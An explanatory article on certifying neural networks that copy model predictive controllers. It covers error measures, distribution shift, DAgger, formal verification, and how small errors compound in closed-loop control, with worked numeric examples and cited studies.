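# Certifying neural networks that imitate a reference controller, and what happens when conditions shift

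## What it means to certify a network by comparing it with a reference

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers sometimes use one to copy a trusted controller. They record what the controller does in many situations, train the network to give the same outputs, and then run the network in the controller's place, usually because it is faster or uses less memory. If the network controls a machine that can hurt people, someone must show that the network is safe. A common way is to show that it behaves like the original controller.

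The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor, a robot arm, or a patient's blood sugar. Its state is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed. The controller is the algorithm that reads measurements of the plant and chooses the next action. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois use the example of a car's speed control. Measuring the speed and correcting the throttle as the car moves works better than calculating a throttle angle in advance, because the car's mass varies with the number of passengers, and hills and wind also affect its speed. The plant and controller then form a closed loop, which a textbook summary from Caltech describes as systems "interconnected in a cycle", each influencing the other.

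The feedback loop makes a controller harder to copy than an image classifier. A slightly wrong action changes the plant's state, and therefore the measurements on which the next action depends, whereas mislabeling one photograph does not affect the next photograph.

A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or seriously injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Certification is an authority's formal decision that such a system meets the rules for its intended use. For American civil aircraft, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The applicant must provide assurance, which Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) define in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* as justified confidence that people can rely on a product. Writing for NASA, partly to inform the FAA, they count any record from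 development, such as a test result, as evidence if it comes with a statement of fact someone can check. They left open how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger.

### Why engineers replace a controller they already trust

The reference controller is the trusted controller, table or model that the network learns to copy. It is very often a form of model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the plant. At every control interval, it searches for the sequence of future actions that gives the best predicted result over some horizon without breaking any constraint, such as a maximum temperature. It applies only the first action, takes a new measurement, and repeats the search.

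MPC requires a lot of computation because it solves an optimisation problem repeatedly. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to speed this up. An inexpensive processor may not find the next action in time for a plant with fast dynamics, especially in robust MPC, which has to satisfy the constraints under any disturbance up to a stated size. Faster solvers help in some cases. The optimisation can also be solved in advance for every state and the answers stored in a lookup table, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the horizon and soon exceeds the memory of an embedded computer. A neural network replaces both the solving and the table with one function evaluation, which can cut computing time by several orders of magnitude.

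Insulin pumps are one practical use for networks that imitate a controller. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports a trial in which fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used an experimental insulin controller and a network version of it for 20 hours each. The network needed a sixth of the computation. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a later trial, with six adults, of a network intended to fit into existing hardware. That network takes 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version, according to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Memory is also the obstacle in aviation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and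 colleagues, 2026) describes a collision-avoidance table that exceeds 2 GB even after heavy reduction, while a current flight computer has 512 MB.

A properly designed MPC controller comes with proofs that it will keep its constraints, that the plant will settle, and that the optimisation will still have a solution at the next step. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues point out that a network copy loses these guarantees unless the method of copying preserves them by design. Some methods preserve them strictly, others only with a certain probability, and many do not preserve them at all. Anyone who wants to certify the copy therefore has to rebuild the safety case, and the obvious evidence to use is the copy's agreement with the reference.

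### From agreement to safety

The approximation error is the difference between the reference's output and the network's output for the same input. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) defines it as e(x) = κ(x) − κ_NN(x), where x is the state, κ the reference and κ_NN the network. Agreement means that this error, or the difference in the resulting behaviour, stays within a stated limit.

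The insulin research compares the network with the original algorithm on both outputs and behaviour. The review of insulin systems reports that 99% of the miniature network's small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, with no deviations when blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL, where surplus insulin is most dangerous. The University of Virginia found that patients spent 86% of the time in the target range with the network and 87% with the original. Neither figure can replace the other, because the dose figure gives no limit for the remaining 1% of doses, and the time in range, averaged over fifteen people for less than a day each, could hide a brief but serious disagreement.

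The limit can also be one-sided. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* deals with surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slower models or computations. In its example, a surrogate estimates braking distance. Overestimating the distance reduces performance somewhat, but underestimating it may cause a crash, so the method adds an offset to the output to make underestimates sufficiently improbable.

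Whatever form the limit takes, an argument that runs from "the network agrees with the reference" to "the network is safe" depends on four claims:

1. The network matches the reference on the tested cases.
2. The tested cases represent what the system will meet in service.
3. The reference is safe in those cases.
4. Small differences in output cause only small differences in behaviour.

They need separate evidence, since a developer can establish any one of them without learning much about the others.

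The claim that the network matches the reference on the tested cases is the easiest to check, because running the reference gives the correct answer for any input. (Developers of image recognition, by contrast, must pay people to label pictures.) The evidence can include errors measured on cases held back from training and mathematical bounds on the worst error over a whole region. Agogino and colleagues note that the usual performance metrics in this kind of learning are averages, which do not readily relate to safety objectives. They also ask for the comparison to be repeated once the trained network has become executable code on the target computer, since pruning and other conversions can alter it. Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) tests, in which the real control computer runs against a simulated plant in real time, can provide part of that check. The network must also stay unchanged after the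 comparison. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the diabetes centre at the University of Virginia, hopes that future versions will learn from the wearer's data, but a network that did so would gradually diverge from the one compared in the trial.

Whether the tested cases represent service depends on conditions outside the test. The reference distribution is the collection of states, parameters and operating conditions, with their frequencies, on which developers compared the network with the reference. Agogino and colleagues call a dataset representative if it accurately reflects the characteristics of the population it comes from and their relative proportions. Nobody knows the true distribution of inputs in service beforehand, so the test data stand in for it. A further million cases from the same simulator would make the error estimate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about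 how well the test data match service. A careful description of the intended operating conditions, which aviation engineers call the operational design domain, does help reduce it, together with physical tests and data gathered in use.

The safety of the reference must be established separately from the comparison, because a network that copies a dangerous action exactly has an approximation error of zero. It may rest on a proof, on years of service, or on a decision to treat the reference as the specification, as Christensen and colleagues do with the collision-avoidance table. Proofs also have conditions. Those for MPC apply to the plant as the controller's internal model describes it, within the disturbances the designer allowed for. Evidence about the reference is therefore valid only within a certain range, and outside that range, agreement with the reference does not show that the network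 is safe.

Small differences between the network's outputs and the reference's do not alone generally guarantee that the closed loop is stable or respects its constraints, as Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) state in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. Designers can, however, make that guarantee hold for a particular system. Alsmeier and colleagues treat the network's error as a disturbance on the control input and design the reference from the start as a robust MPC controller that tolerates disturbances up to a set limit. The reference's guarantees then also apply to the network, provided that its error stays below that limit at every permitted state.

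Wang and colleagues use random sampling to show with high confidence that a bound holds for all but a small proportion of starting states. They acknowledge that this does not by itself establish stability, because their theorem needs the bound to hold everywhere. The evidence for stability therefore includes a mathematical analysis of the error margin, which is the largest disturbance, including approximation error, under which the closed loop is still provably safe. It also includes simulations in which the network itself drives the plant, since feeding the network recorded states that the reference visited tests only whether its outputs match the reference's.

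### What can shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the reference distribution and the conditions the system encounters in service. Agogino and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for conditions sufficiently different from the operational design domain. The wider sense suits controllers better, because a change in how often conditions occur can cause harm even if the conditions themselves are not new. A network that is accurate on average may be inaccurate near the edge of its tested range, and in service it may operate there more often than planned.

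Gonzalez Arango and colleagues give a general equation for a plant that helps separate the things that can change. The next state depends on the present state x, the control action u, the time, a disturbance w, and the plant's own parameters θ. The sensor readings also depend on measurement noise v.

The states a plant visits can shift even when the plant and its surroundings stay the same. An operator may ask for sharper manoeuvres, or the network's small errors may take the plant into states it never reached under the reference. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) gives an example from electricity grids, where operators need to know whether the grid would survive the loss of any single component. They use a learned score that takes little compute to pick out the losses that look harmless, and skip the full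 calculation for those. If a learned controller then drives the grid into a more stressed regime, the same score corresponds to a higher true probability of an overload, and the operators skip too many dangerous cases. Such shifts undermine the measured agreement between the network and the reference, because nobody measured it in the states that now occur.

A parameter shift is a change in the plant's parameters, θ, such as when a car takes on passengers, a joint loses its lubricant, or a valve begins to respond late. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues treat θ as uncertain but constant over time, which is convenient but describes an aircraft poorly, because its mass falls as it burns fuel. If the network and the reference still compute the same actions from the same states as before, they agree as closely as they did, and repeating the comparison would reveal no problem. It would not show whether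 the reference is safe for the altered plant, or how much a small error in the action now affects the plant's behavior.

The remaining kind of shift is a change in the surroundings or hardware. Gusts may become stronger than any in the simulation; Agogino and colleagues mention weather and time of day as typical differences between training and use. A sensor may develop a bias, so that the network and the reference receive the same false reading and could agree perfectly on the wrong action. A delay belongs with the plant's parameters if it arises in the plant, as with the late valve, but it belongs here if a measurement arrives late because the data link is busy. In practice the kinds occur together. A heavier aircraft also flies through different states, and a storm produces both stronger disturbances and noisier measurements.

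### A small example

A plant with a single state is enough to make these distinctions concrete:

x′ = 1.2x + u + w

Here x is the plant's deviation from its target, for instance how many degrees too warm a tank is, and x′ is the deviation one time step later. The controller chooses u. The disturbance w comes from outside and lies between −0.4 and 0.4 at each step. With no control and no disturbance, the deviation would grow by a fifth at every step.

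The reference controller is u = −0.7x, which pushes back in proportion to the deviation x. This formula stands in for a reference too slow to run on board, and keeps the arithmetic short. Engineers have trained and tested a network to imitate it for x between −1 and 1, and the network's approximation error over that range is at most 0.05. At x = 0.5, for example, the reference output is −0.35 and the network's output is between −0.40 and −0.30. At x = 1.5, the reference output is −1.05, but the test does not bound the network's output.

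Each kind of shift can occur in the example. The states visited shift if x leaves the range from −1 to 1 or spends more time near either end of it. A parameter shifts if the 1.2 changes to another number. The surroundings shift if w exceeds 0.4, and the hardware shifts if the controller receives the value of x from one step earlier.

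## Training the network and measuring its agreement with the reference

Copying a controller is a form of supervised learning, because each training example pairs a state of the plant with the action the reference controller computes for that state.

### The training procedure

Engineers first choose the input region, the set of states in which the network will have to act. If the reference is an MPC controller, its optimisation must have a solution at every state in the region, since otherwise there is no action to copy. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) used as their region the largest set of states from which a controller can keep their four-state plant within its limits indefinitely.

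They then simulated the plant under the reference MPC from random starting states in that region and saved the state and action at every step, which gave them 30,000 state-action pairs for each network.

The network's weights, its adjustable numbers, start at random values. The training procedure changes them to reduce the mean squared error over the N recorded pairs:

L = (1/N) Σ (κ(xᵢ) − κ_NN(xᵢ))²

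The training algorithm calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower L, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times. Squaring the errors keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling, and makes an error of 0.2 count four times as much as an error of 0.1.

The last step is to test the network on held-out points, which are examples not used in training. Engineers usually keep a validation set for choosing between versions of the network and a separate test set for the final measurement. Nurbayeva and Rubagotti (2024), in *Safely Imitating Predictive Control Policies for Real-Time Human-Aware Manipulator Motion Planning*, trained networks to steer a robot arm around a moving person. They split their recordings of 13 people by person, with ten for training, two for validation and one for testing. If they had split them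 by moment instead, the test set would have contained positions almost identical to training positions from a fraction of a second earlier.

### Why an MPC control law is hard to copy

An MPC controller typically minimises the squared distance from the target plus the squared control effort, summed over the horizon. If the plant's model is linear and the objective is quadratic, the control law is piecewise linear, meaning that the state space divides into regions and the action follows one linear formula in each. The set of binding constraints changes at the border between two regions, so the formula changes and the control law has a kink. In the one-state plant described earlier, if the actuator could push no harder than 0.5, the action would follow u = −0.7x up to about x = 0.71 and then stay at −0.5.

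Most of the networks in this research use ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is also piecewise linear, so it can represent a linear MPC law exactly, typically with fewer than 100 neurons for a plant with few states, according to earlier work that Sosnin and Tsay cite. Training rarely finds this exact representation. If few samples fall near a kink, a network can round it off with little change in the average error.

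Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, found a large error of this kind in a small network for an electronic power converter. They trained the network on 5,000 samples spread uniformly over the feasible states. Its largest error was 0.24, on a control action that ranges from 0 to 1. This error occurred where the current was at its lower limit of zero and the voltage was 6.79, close to its upper limit of 7.

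A nonlinear plant may also have more than one optimal action in a given state. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal controller may then choose any of them. Suppose a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both are optimal. If the training data contain both choices for the same state, the output with the smallest squared error is their average, which steers the vehicle straight at the obstacle. A solver that always picks the nearer side avoids these conflicting examples, but its control law jumps at the midline. A ReLU network is continuous, so its error near the jump must reach at least about half the size of the jump.

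### Which states to sample

The simplest way to choose states is an evenly spaced grid. It covers the whole region, including states that rarely occur, but its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten values for each of four inputs make 10,000 queries. Nurbayeva and Rubagotti's network has 48 inputs, so the same grid would need 10⁴⁸. Random sampling avoids this growth but leaves gaps. *A Sensitivity-based Data Augmentation Framework for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation* (2020) fills them with approximate examples, which take far less computation than solving the full optimisation. In that paper, a network trained on sparse samples produced trajectories far from those of the MPC controller, while one trained on the enlarged set followed them almost exactly.

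Another plan, called behaviour cloning, is to record the reference's own runs, as Sosnin and Tsay did. The samples then cover states the plant reaches under the reference, but the network may take the plant elsewhere. In the one-state example, the plant under the reference obeys x′ = 0.5x + w, so a run that starts between −0.8 and 0.8 never leaves that interval (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8). The recordings therefore contain no example of x = 0.85. A network error of 0.05 in the wrong direction can take the plant there in one step, and the network then computes its next action at a state where no example has constrained its output. *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) gives the theoretical result that the error of such a copy grows with the square of the run's length.

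Dataset aggregation (DAgger), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, collects examples in the states that the network itself reaches:

1. Train a network on examples from the reference's runs.
2. Let the network control a simulated plant, and record the states it reaches.
3. Run the reference at each of those states to find the action it would have taken.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

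Step 3 is impractical if the expert is a human driver, but an MPC controller can compute an action for any feasible state. Developers need to avoid collecting useless states while the network is still poor. *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* (2023) describes runs in which the reference or the network, chosen at random, supplies the action. Nurbayeva and Rubagotti let the MPC controller generate all the data for the first 30 of 2,000 training rounds, because an untrained network would often violate the constraints and reach states where MPC has no solution.

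### The UR5 experiment

Nurbayeva and Rubagotti compared these ways of collecting data on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The reference is a nonlinear MPC controller that moves the arm between two positions while a person works nearby. The speed limit drops as the person gets closer, so that the arm can always stop before contact. Every 50 milliseconds the network receives six joint angles and the coordinates of 14 points on the person's upper body, and outputs six joint speeds.

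To make the comparison fair, one version of behaviour cloning received its data gradually, as DAgger does, except that the MPC controller was always in control. Over the last 100 rounds, its training loss averaged 12.4% higher than DAgger's and its validation loss 18.5% higher. The training figure is weak evidence because the two methods had collected different states by then. The trials on the physical arm, with recorded human movements played back in simulation, are more informative. In 50 trials with a person who came on average 10 cm closer than the people in the training data, the DAgger networks finished the task faster than the cloned ones.

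The best DAgger network still broke the speed limits 33.42% of the time in one run that ended with the person close to the arm. The researchers then added a safety filter, a small optimisation that replaces the network's output with the nearest action within the limits. This stopped the violations, but some of the cloned networks then failed to reach the target in some trials. The researchers attribute these failures to the filter slowing the arm into configurations absent from the training data, where the networks' outputs were meaningless. The DAgger networks did not have this problem. When the researchers moved the person much closer, the unfiltered network broke the limits 40.67% of the time, while the filtered network and the MPC controller never did.

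Other experiments mostly favour DAgger too. *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots* (2022) compared it with behaviour cloning and three methods that infer the controller's objective. Over 100 random tasks, DAgger brought the robot significantly closer to the goal than any of the others. *Modelling Controllers for Cyber Physical Systems Using Neural Networks* (Mohan Kumar, 2022), a short preprint, trained networks to control a simulated bicycle robot. Networks cloned from 400,000 and 800,000 examples followed the MPC controller well from starting states inside the training bounds but badly from states outside them. Adding noise to as many as 1.4 million examples did not help. With 120,000 examples, DAgger did well from both kinds of starting state. Its error rose from 0.32 to 0.43 after two rounds, as the network reached unfamiliar states, then fell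 to 0.23 after ten. The preprint supports the comparison with plots but gives no error figures for the networks cloned from the large datasets.

*Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (2022) reports, however, that DAgger did less well than another adaptive method. Both sample states that the network reaches, but the other method learns from more of each optimal path computed from those states. For linear MPC, Ahn (2022), in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning*, found that a different method of this family worked better than behaviour cloning. The advantage these methods share seems to come from sampling the states that the network reaches.

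### What becomes fixed in the weights

A network can respond only to its inputs. If the developers held a quantity constant while generating the training data and did not supply it as an input, the learned weights depend on that constant value.

The UR5 network has no input for the target position, so Nurbayeva and Rubagotti trained separate networks for the two targets. The speed limits also depend on constants: the person's top speed (2 metres per second), the time the system needs to react (100 milliseconds), and the rate at which each part of the arm can brake. If the arm later carried a heavy tool and braked more slowly, an engineer could enter the new braking rate in the MPC controller, but the network would keep producing speeds suited to the old rate until someone retrained it. Testing the network on held-out points would not detect this problem, because the reference controller labelled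 those points using the same constants as the training data.

The same thing can happen in the one-state plant. Suppose the designer chooses the reference so that the deviation halves at each step. This gives u = −0.7x for a growth factor of 1.2 and u = −0.9x for a growth factor of 1.4. Suppose also that a network is trained only at 1.2, with x as its only input. If the factor changes to 1.4 and the designer updates the reference, the network's output differs from the new reference by about 0.2 at x = 1, four times the tested limit of 0.05. One remedy is to make the factor an additional input and vary it during training.

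The reference can also have information that the network lacks. While generating training data, the UR5's MPC controller could look up the person's next movements in the recording. In the physical tests, neither the controller nor the network had this information. The researchers therefore compared the network with a somewhat different reference from the one it had imitated, and a statement of agreement should specify which reference it refers to.

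### Measures of agreement

The mean error is the average size of the approximation error over the test points, so it can be small even when the errors in a small region are large. Suppose engineers test a second, worse network for the one-state plant at 100,000 states between −1 and 1. The error is 0.001 at 99,990 of them and 0.8 at the other ten, which are all very close to x = 1. The mean error is about 0.0011, and even the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, is only 0.008. But at x = 1 the network outputs +0.1 instead of −0.7. One step later the deviation is 1.3 plus the disturbance, so it can reach 1.7, which would destroy a tank that fails at 1.5. The reference would have kept the deviation at 0.9 or below.

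The maximum error exposes this fault if the test includes a state where it occurs. If the bad states make up one ten-thousandth of the range, a test at 1,000 random states will miss them about nine times in ten. The largest error in a sample is therefore only a lower limit on the largest error in the region. The maximum can also make a network look worse than it is, because it doesn't show where or how often the error occurs. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) points out that an error above the paper's proven limit would stop the plant from settling only if it also occurred at the most harmful place. Schwan and colleagues proved by a separate calculation that their power converter network is stable despite its error of 0.24.

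Some controllers choose from a short list of options, such as telling a pilot to climb or descend. For these controllers, engineers can measure the share of test cases in which the network and the reference choose differently. A share of 1% could consist of near ties in which either option would do, or of encounters seconds before a collision in which the network gives the opposite advice. Engineers therefore need to break the differences down by severity before they can use this measure to assess safety.

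All these measures compare single outputs. To compare behaviour, engineers simulate the plant twice from the same starting state with the same disturbances, once under each controller, and measure the distance between the two trajectories. One such distance is the largest difference at any one moment, but it exaggerates small delays. If the reference opens a valve fully at 3.0 seconds and the network does so at 3.1, the valve positions differ by 100% for a tenth of a second. Conformance allows for small delays by using two tolerances, τ for time and ε for value. Two trajectories conform if every point on either one has a counterpart on the other that is at most τ away in time and at most ε away in value. With τ = 0.1 seconds, the two valve trajectories conform even with ε = 0. The time tolerance can hide a delay that matters, though, since a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in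 0.1 seconds. Trajectory measures also cover only the simulated starting states and disturbances, and two close trajectories can lie on opposite sides of a safety limit.

Robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain plants, uses the gap metric, which reflects how similarly two systems behave under feedback. This can differ greatly from how they behave alone. The graph of a linear system is the set of all its matching pairs of input and output signals, and the gap between two systems is the sine of the largest angle between their graphs, so it lies between 0 and 1. For example, without control, the deviation dies away in the plant x′ = 0.99x + u but grows without limit in x′ = 1.01x + u. With u = −0.7x, they become x′ = 0.29x and x′ = 0.31x, which are almost the same, so the gap between the two plants is small.

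Engineers can also apply the gap metric to controllers. If the gap between the reference and its replacement is smaller than the stability margin of the original closed loop, the new closed loop is stable. But a neural network is nonlinear, so they would have to linearize it around one operating point, which removes the kinks and saturation where copying is hardest. A small gap also doesn't guarantee that the plant will stay within its constraints.

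### Computing the largest error over a region

An optimisation solver can find the maximum error without relying on samples. It searches the region for the state x that maximises |κ(x) − κ_NN(x)|. Schwan and colleagues express both controllers as linear equations and inequalities with binary variables, which makes the problem a mixed-integer programme. Each ReLU neuron has one variable, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if its output is zero. The MPC controller is represented by the conditions that its optimal action must satisfy, with one binary variable for each inequality constraint to indicate whether it binds.

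Sixty neurons alone allow up to 2⁶⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁸, so the solver uses branch and bound. It first lets the on/off variables take any value between 0 and 1. The solution to this much easier problem is an upper limit on the error. The solver then fixes one variable at a time at 0 or 1, which splits the problem into branches, and discards any branch whose upper limit is below the largest error already found. When no branches remain, the solver has the exact maximum error and the state at which it occurs.

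Schwan and colleagues found the error of 0.24 this way. For the same converter, they also built a robust MPC controller that tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1 on the control input, and trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons to copy it. The network's largest error was 0.073. Because this is below 0.1, the robust controller's guarantees apply to the network throughout the feasible region.

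Schwan and colleagues found that the time needed to solve the calculation grows exponentially with the number of neurons and layers, and also increases with the MPC horizon, which adds constraints. Sosnin and Tsay tried the calculation on networks of only 60 neurons, for a plant with four states and two control inputs, with a limit of one hour on a server. Depending on how they had prepared the problem, the solver finished 63 to 73 cases out of 100 for networks with six layers of ten neurons, and 19 to 25 for networks with a single layer of 60. They attribute much of the difficulty to the equations for the MPC controller. When they instead calculated where the plant could be after four steps under the network, which does not involve the MPC controller, the solver finished all 100 of the single-layer cases. Sampling is not necessarily faster if the required confidence is high. Schwan and colleagues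 cite a statistical check of a similar-sized problem that took roughly 500 hours to establish stability with a probability of 99%.

Other methods compute an upper bound instead of the exact maximum. Alsmeier and colleagues list semidefinite programming among the ways to bound the difference between a network and an MPC controller. This method can replace the neurons' on/off behaviour with quadratic inequalities that the neurons always satisfy. The solver then finds the worst case consistent with those inequalities. The resulting bound is safe to use but may exceed the true maximum, because the inequalities also allow combinations of neuron values that the real network cannot produce.

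Methods that pass upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer are faster still. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that these limits are valid but may be too loose to prove anything on their own. In Sosnin and Tsay's six-layer networks, the simplest version gave an output range with an average width of 130, compared with 23 for the exact calculation. Current verifiers therefore combine these limits with branch and bound, splitting the region until the limits are tight enough. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that handles many pieces in parallel on graphics processors and can solve control problems that are difficult for traditional methods. Analyzing the network faster does not by itself remove the computation needed to represent the MPC controller.

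For nonlinear MPC, the main obstacle is describing the reference exactly with equations. The conditions that identify the best action in the linear case may also hold for actions that are only better than their immediate neighbours. Wang and colleagues bound how much higher the cost function is for the network's planned actions than for the best possible plan, instead of comparing actions. For a reference like the UR5's, evidence about the largest error still comes mostly from sampling, or from bounds based on how densely the training data cover the region.

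## How small errors act in the closed loop, and how a margin absorbs them

The network and the plant form a closed loop, so errors in the network's output affect its later inputs. Whether these errors fade or grow depends on the plant and the controller together. Both can happen with the one-state plant x′ = 1.2x + u + w.

### One error followed through the loop

Write the network's output as −0.7x + e, where e is its error. For x between −1 and 1, e is at most 0.05 in either direction. The plant under the network then obeys

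x′ = 1.2x − 0.7x + e + w = 0.5x + e + w

Suppose engineers simulate the reference and the network from the same state with the same disturbances, and the network makes a single error of 0.05 at the first step. The two runs are 0.05 apart after one step, 0.025 after two and 0.0125 after three, because the controller corrects any deviation it measures, whatever the cause. Even if the network errs by 0.05 in the same direction at every step, the runs never differ by more than 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.1.

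This depends on the feedback. If the computer replayed a fixed list of actions and ignored the measurements, the factor would be 1.2 instead of 0.5, and the same single error would grow to about 1.9 after twenty steps.

The loop factor of 0.5 also limits how far the plant can deviate from its target. If the plant is within 0.9 of its target, the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.9, so a run that starts within 0.9 stays there. In general, the bound is the largest total disturbance divided by one minus the loop factor, which here is (0.4 + 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.9. For the reference controller alone, the bound is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

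The limit of 0.05 holds only while the state is in the tested range, between −1 and 1. If the state is in that range now, the error is at most 0.05, so the next state is also in the range, since 0.9 lies inside it. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the argument is not circular, even though the plant stays in the range only if the limit holds.

The network's error e could be as large as 0.1, because the next deviation from x = 1 is at most 0.5 + 0.4 + e, which must stay within 1. The loop therefore tolerates a total disturbance of 0.5, which is its error margin. Outside disturbances can use up 0.4 of this margin, leaving 0.1 for the network, twice what it needs. A tank that fails only at 1.5 would survive larger deviations, but the proof cannot cover them because nobody has bounded the network's error beyond x = 1.

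A limit on the error's size restricts how far the plant drifts from its target, but the plant may still not settle there. Whether a small deviation grows depends on the slope of the error. Suppose the error is 0.9x until it reaches its limit of 0.05. Near the target, the loop factor is then 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so a small deviation grows even without a disturbance. The plant comes to rest at x = 0.1, where 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1.

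### Errors that accumulate over a run

Researchers in imitation learning, the general study of copying an expert's behaviour from examples, call this problem compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that it leads to a bound on the extra cost that grows with the square of the length of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), who introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

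J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π* is the expert, π is the copy, and J is the total cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The quantity ε is the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

The square comes from multiplying two factors of T. The copy has T opportunities to make its first mistake, so the probability that it makes one is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be in states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow. In the worst case, it then incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for at most T steps.

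With ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10 over 100 steps and at most 40 over 200. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the most a run can cost, so it no longer gives any information. The UR5 network acts every 50 milliseconds, so it would take 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. Many copies do much better than the bound, but Ross and colleagues cite tasks in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

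They also give two conditions under which the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. First, engineers must measure ε on the states that the copy itself reaches, which are the states DAgger collects. Second, the expert must be able to recover, so that one wrong action followed by the expert's own actions adds at most some amount u to the cost of the rest of the run. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert needs only a few steps to return to roughly where it would have been, u does not depend on T, but if it cannot recover at all, u can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.

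Both results count an action as either the same as the expert's or different. That works for a controller that picks from a short list of advisories. A network that outputs a joint speed or a feed concentration almost never matches the reference exactly, so by this count ε is 1 even for an excellent copy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a version of this for a simple class of functions on an interval. With n exact samples, a learner can approximate such a function to within about 1/n, but the expected share of mismatches is still 100%. Engineers could round the actions to a finite list of levels, but the rounding errors could also compound.

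### A stable plant that a good copy destabilises

Simchowitz and colleagues then ask how badly errors can compound when actions are continuous. They make assumptions that seem to favour the copy. The plant is stable both on its own and under the expert, meaning that the effect of any push fades exponentially. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the recordings contain no noise. The learning algorithm receives n recorded runs of H steps each. It has no access to the plant's equations and cannot try actions on the plant or get more examples from the expert. The copy must be "simple", meaning that its output is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added random noise that does not depend on the state.

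Under these assumptions, there is a family of problems in which an algorithm can make the error on the expert's own states as small as it likes by collecting more runs. But for every algorithm that produces simple copies, the family includes a problem where the error in operation is larger than the error on the expert's states by a factor of at least 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps in a run. This bound holds up to a constant and a ceiling that depends on how steep and how curved the copy may be. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result does not depend on how the algorithm uses the recordings, so it also applies to methods that try to infer the expert's objective.

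The core of the proof is a pair of linear plants. If the one free parameter in the construction is 0.2, they are:

- Plant 1: p′ = 1.2p + 0.3q + u₁ and q′ = −0.3p + 0.6q + u₂
- Plant 2: p′ = −0.95p + 0.3q + u₁ and q′ = 0.6q + u₂

Both plants settle without control. The expert for plant 1 uses u₁ = −1.2p − 0.3q and u₂ = 0.3p. The expert for plant 2 uses u₁ = 0.95p − 0.3q and u₂ = 0. Suppose every recorded run starts with p = 0. Under either expert, p stays at 0 and q shrinks to 60% of its value at each step, so the two sets of recordings are identical. The recordings show that u₁ contains −0.3q, but not how u₁ should respond to p.

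A copy that matches the recordings therefore has the form u₁ = kp − 0.3q, for some k that the data do not determine. The term −0.3q cancels q's influence on p, which had pulled p back in plant 1. That leaves p′ = (1.2 + k)p in plant 1 and p′ = (−0.95 + k)p in plant 2. For p to shrink, the factor must lie between −1 and 1. The two factors differ by 2.15, more than the width of that range, so no k makes p shrink in both plants. The best compromise, k = −0.125, gives factors of 1.075 and −1.075, and a deviation of 0.001 then grows to about 1.4 in 100 steps.

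In the full construction, the first small deviation arises in a separate region where half the runs start. The expert's action there moves the plant to exactly p = 0, but it follows a curved function that the copy can only approximate, so the copy moves the plant slightly to one side of 0.

In simulations of such a plant, ordinary behaviour cloning got steadily worse in closed loop as training continued, even though its validation loss kept falling. Random actions did better than all the learned controllers, because the plant is stable by itself and the effects of those actions faded. The falling validation loss is more worrying for certification, because an engineer who compared successive versions of the network on held-out states from the expert's runs would have chosen the worst one.

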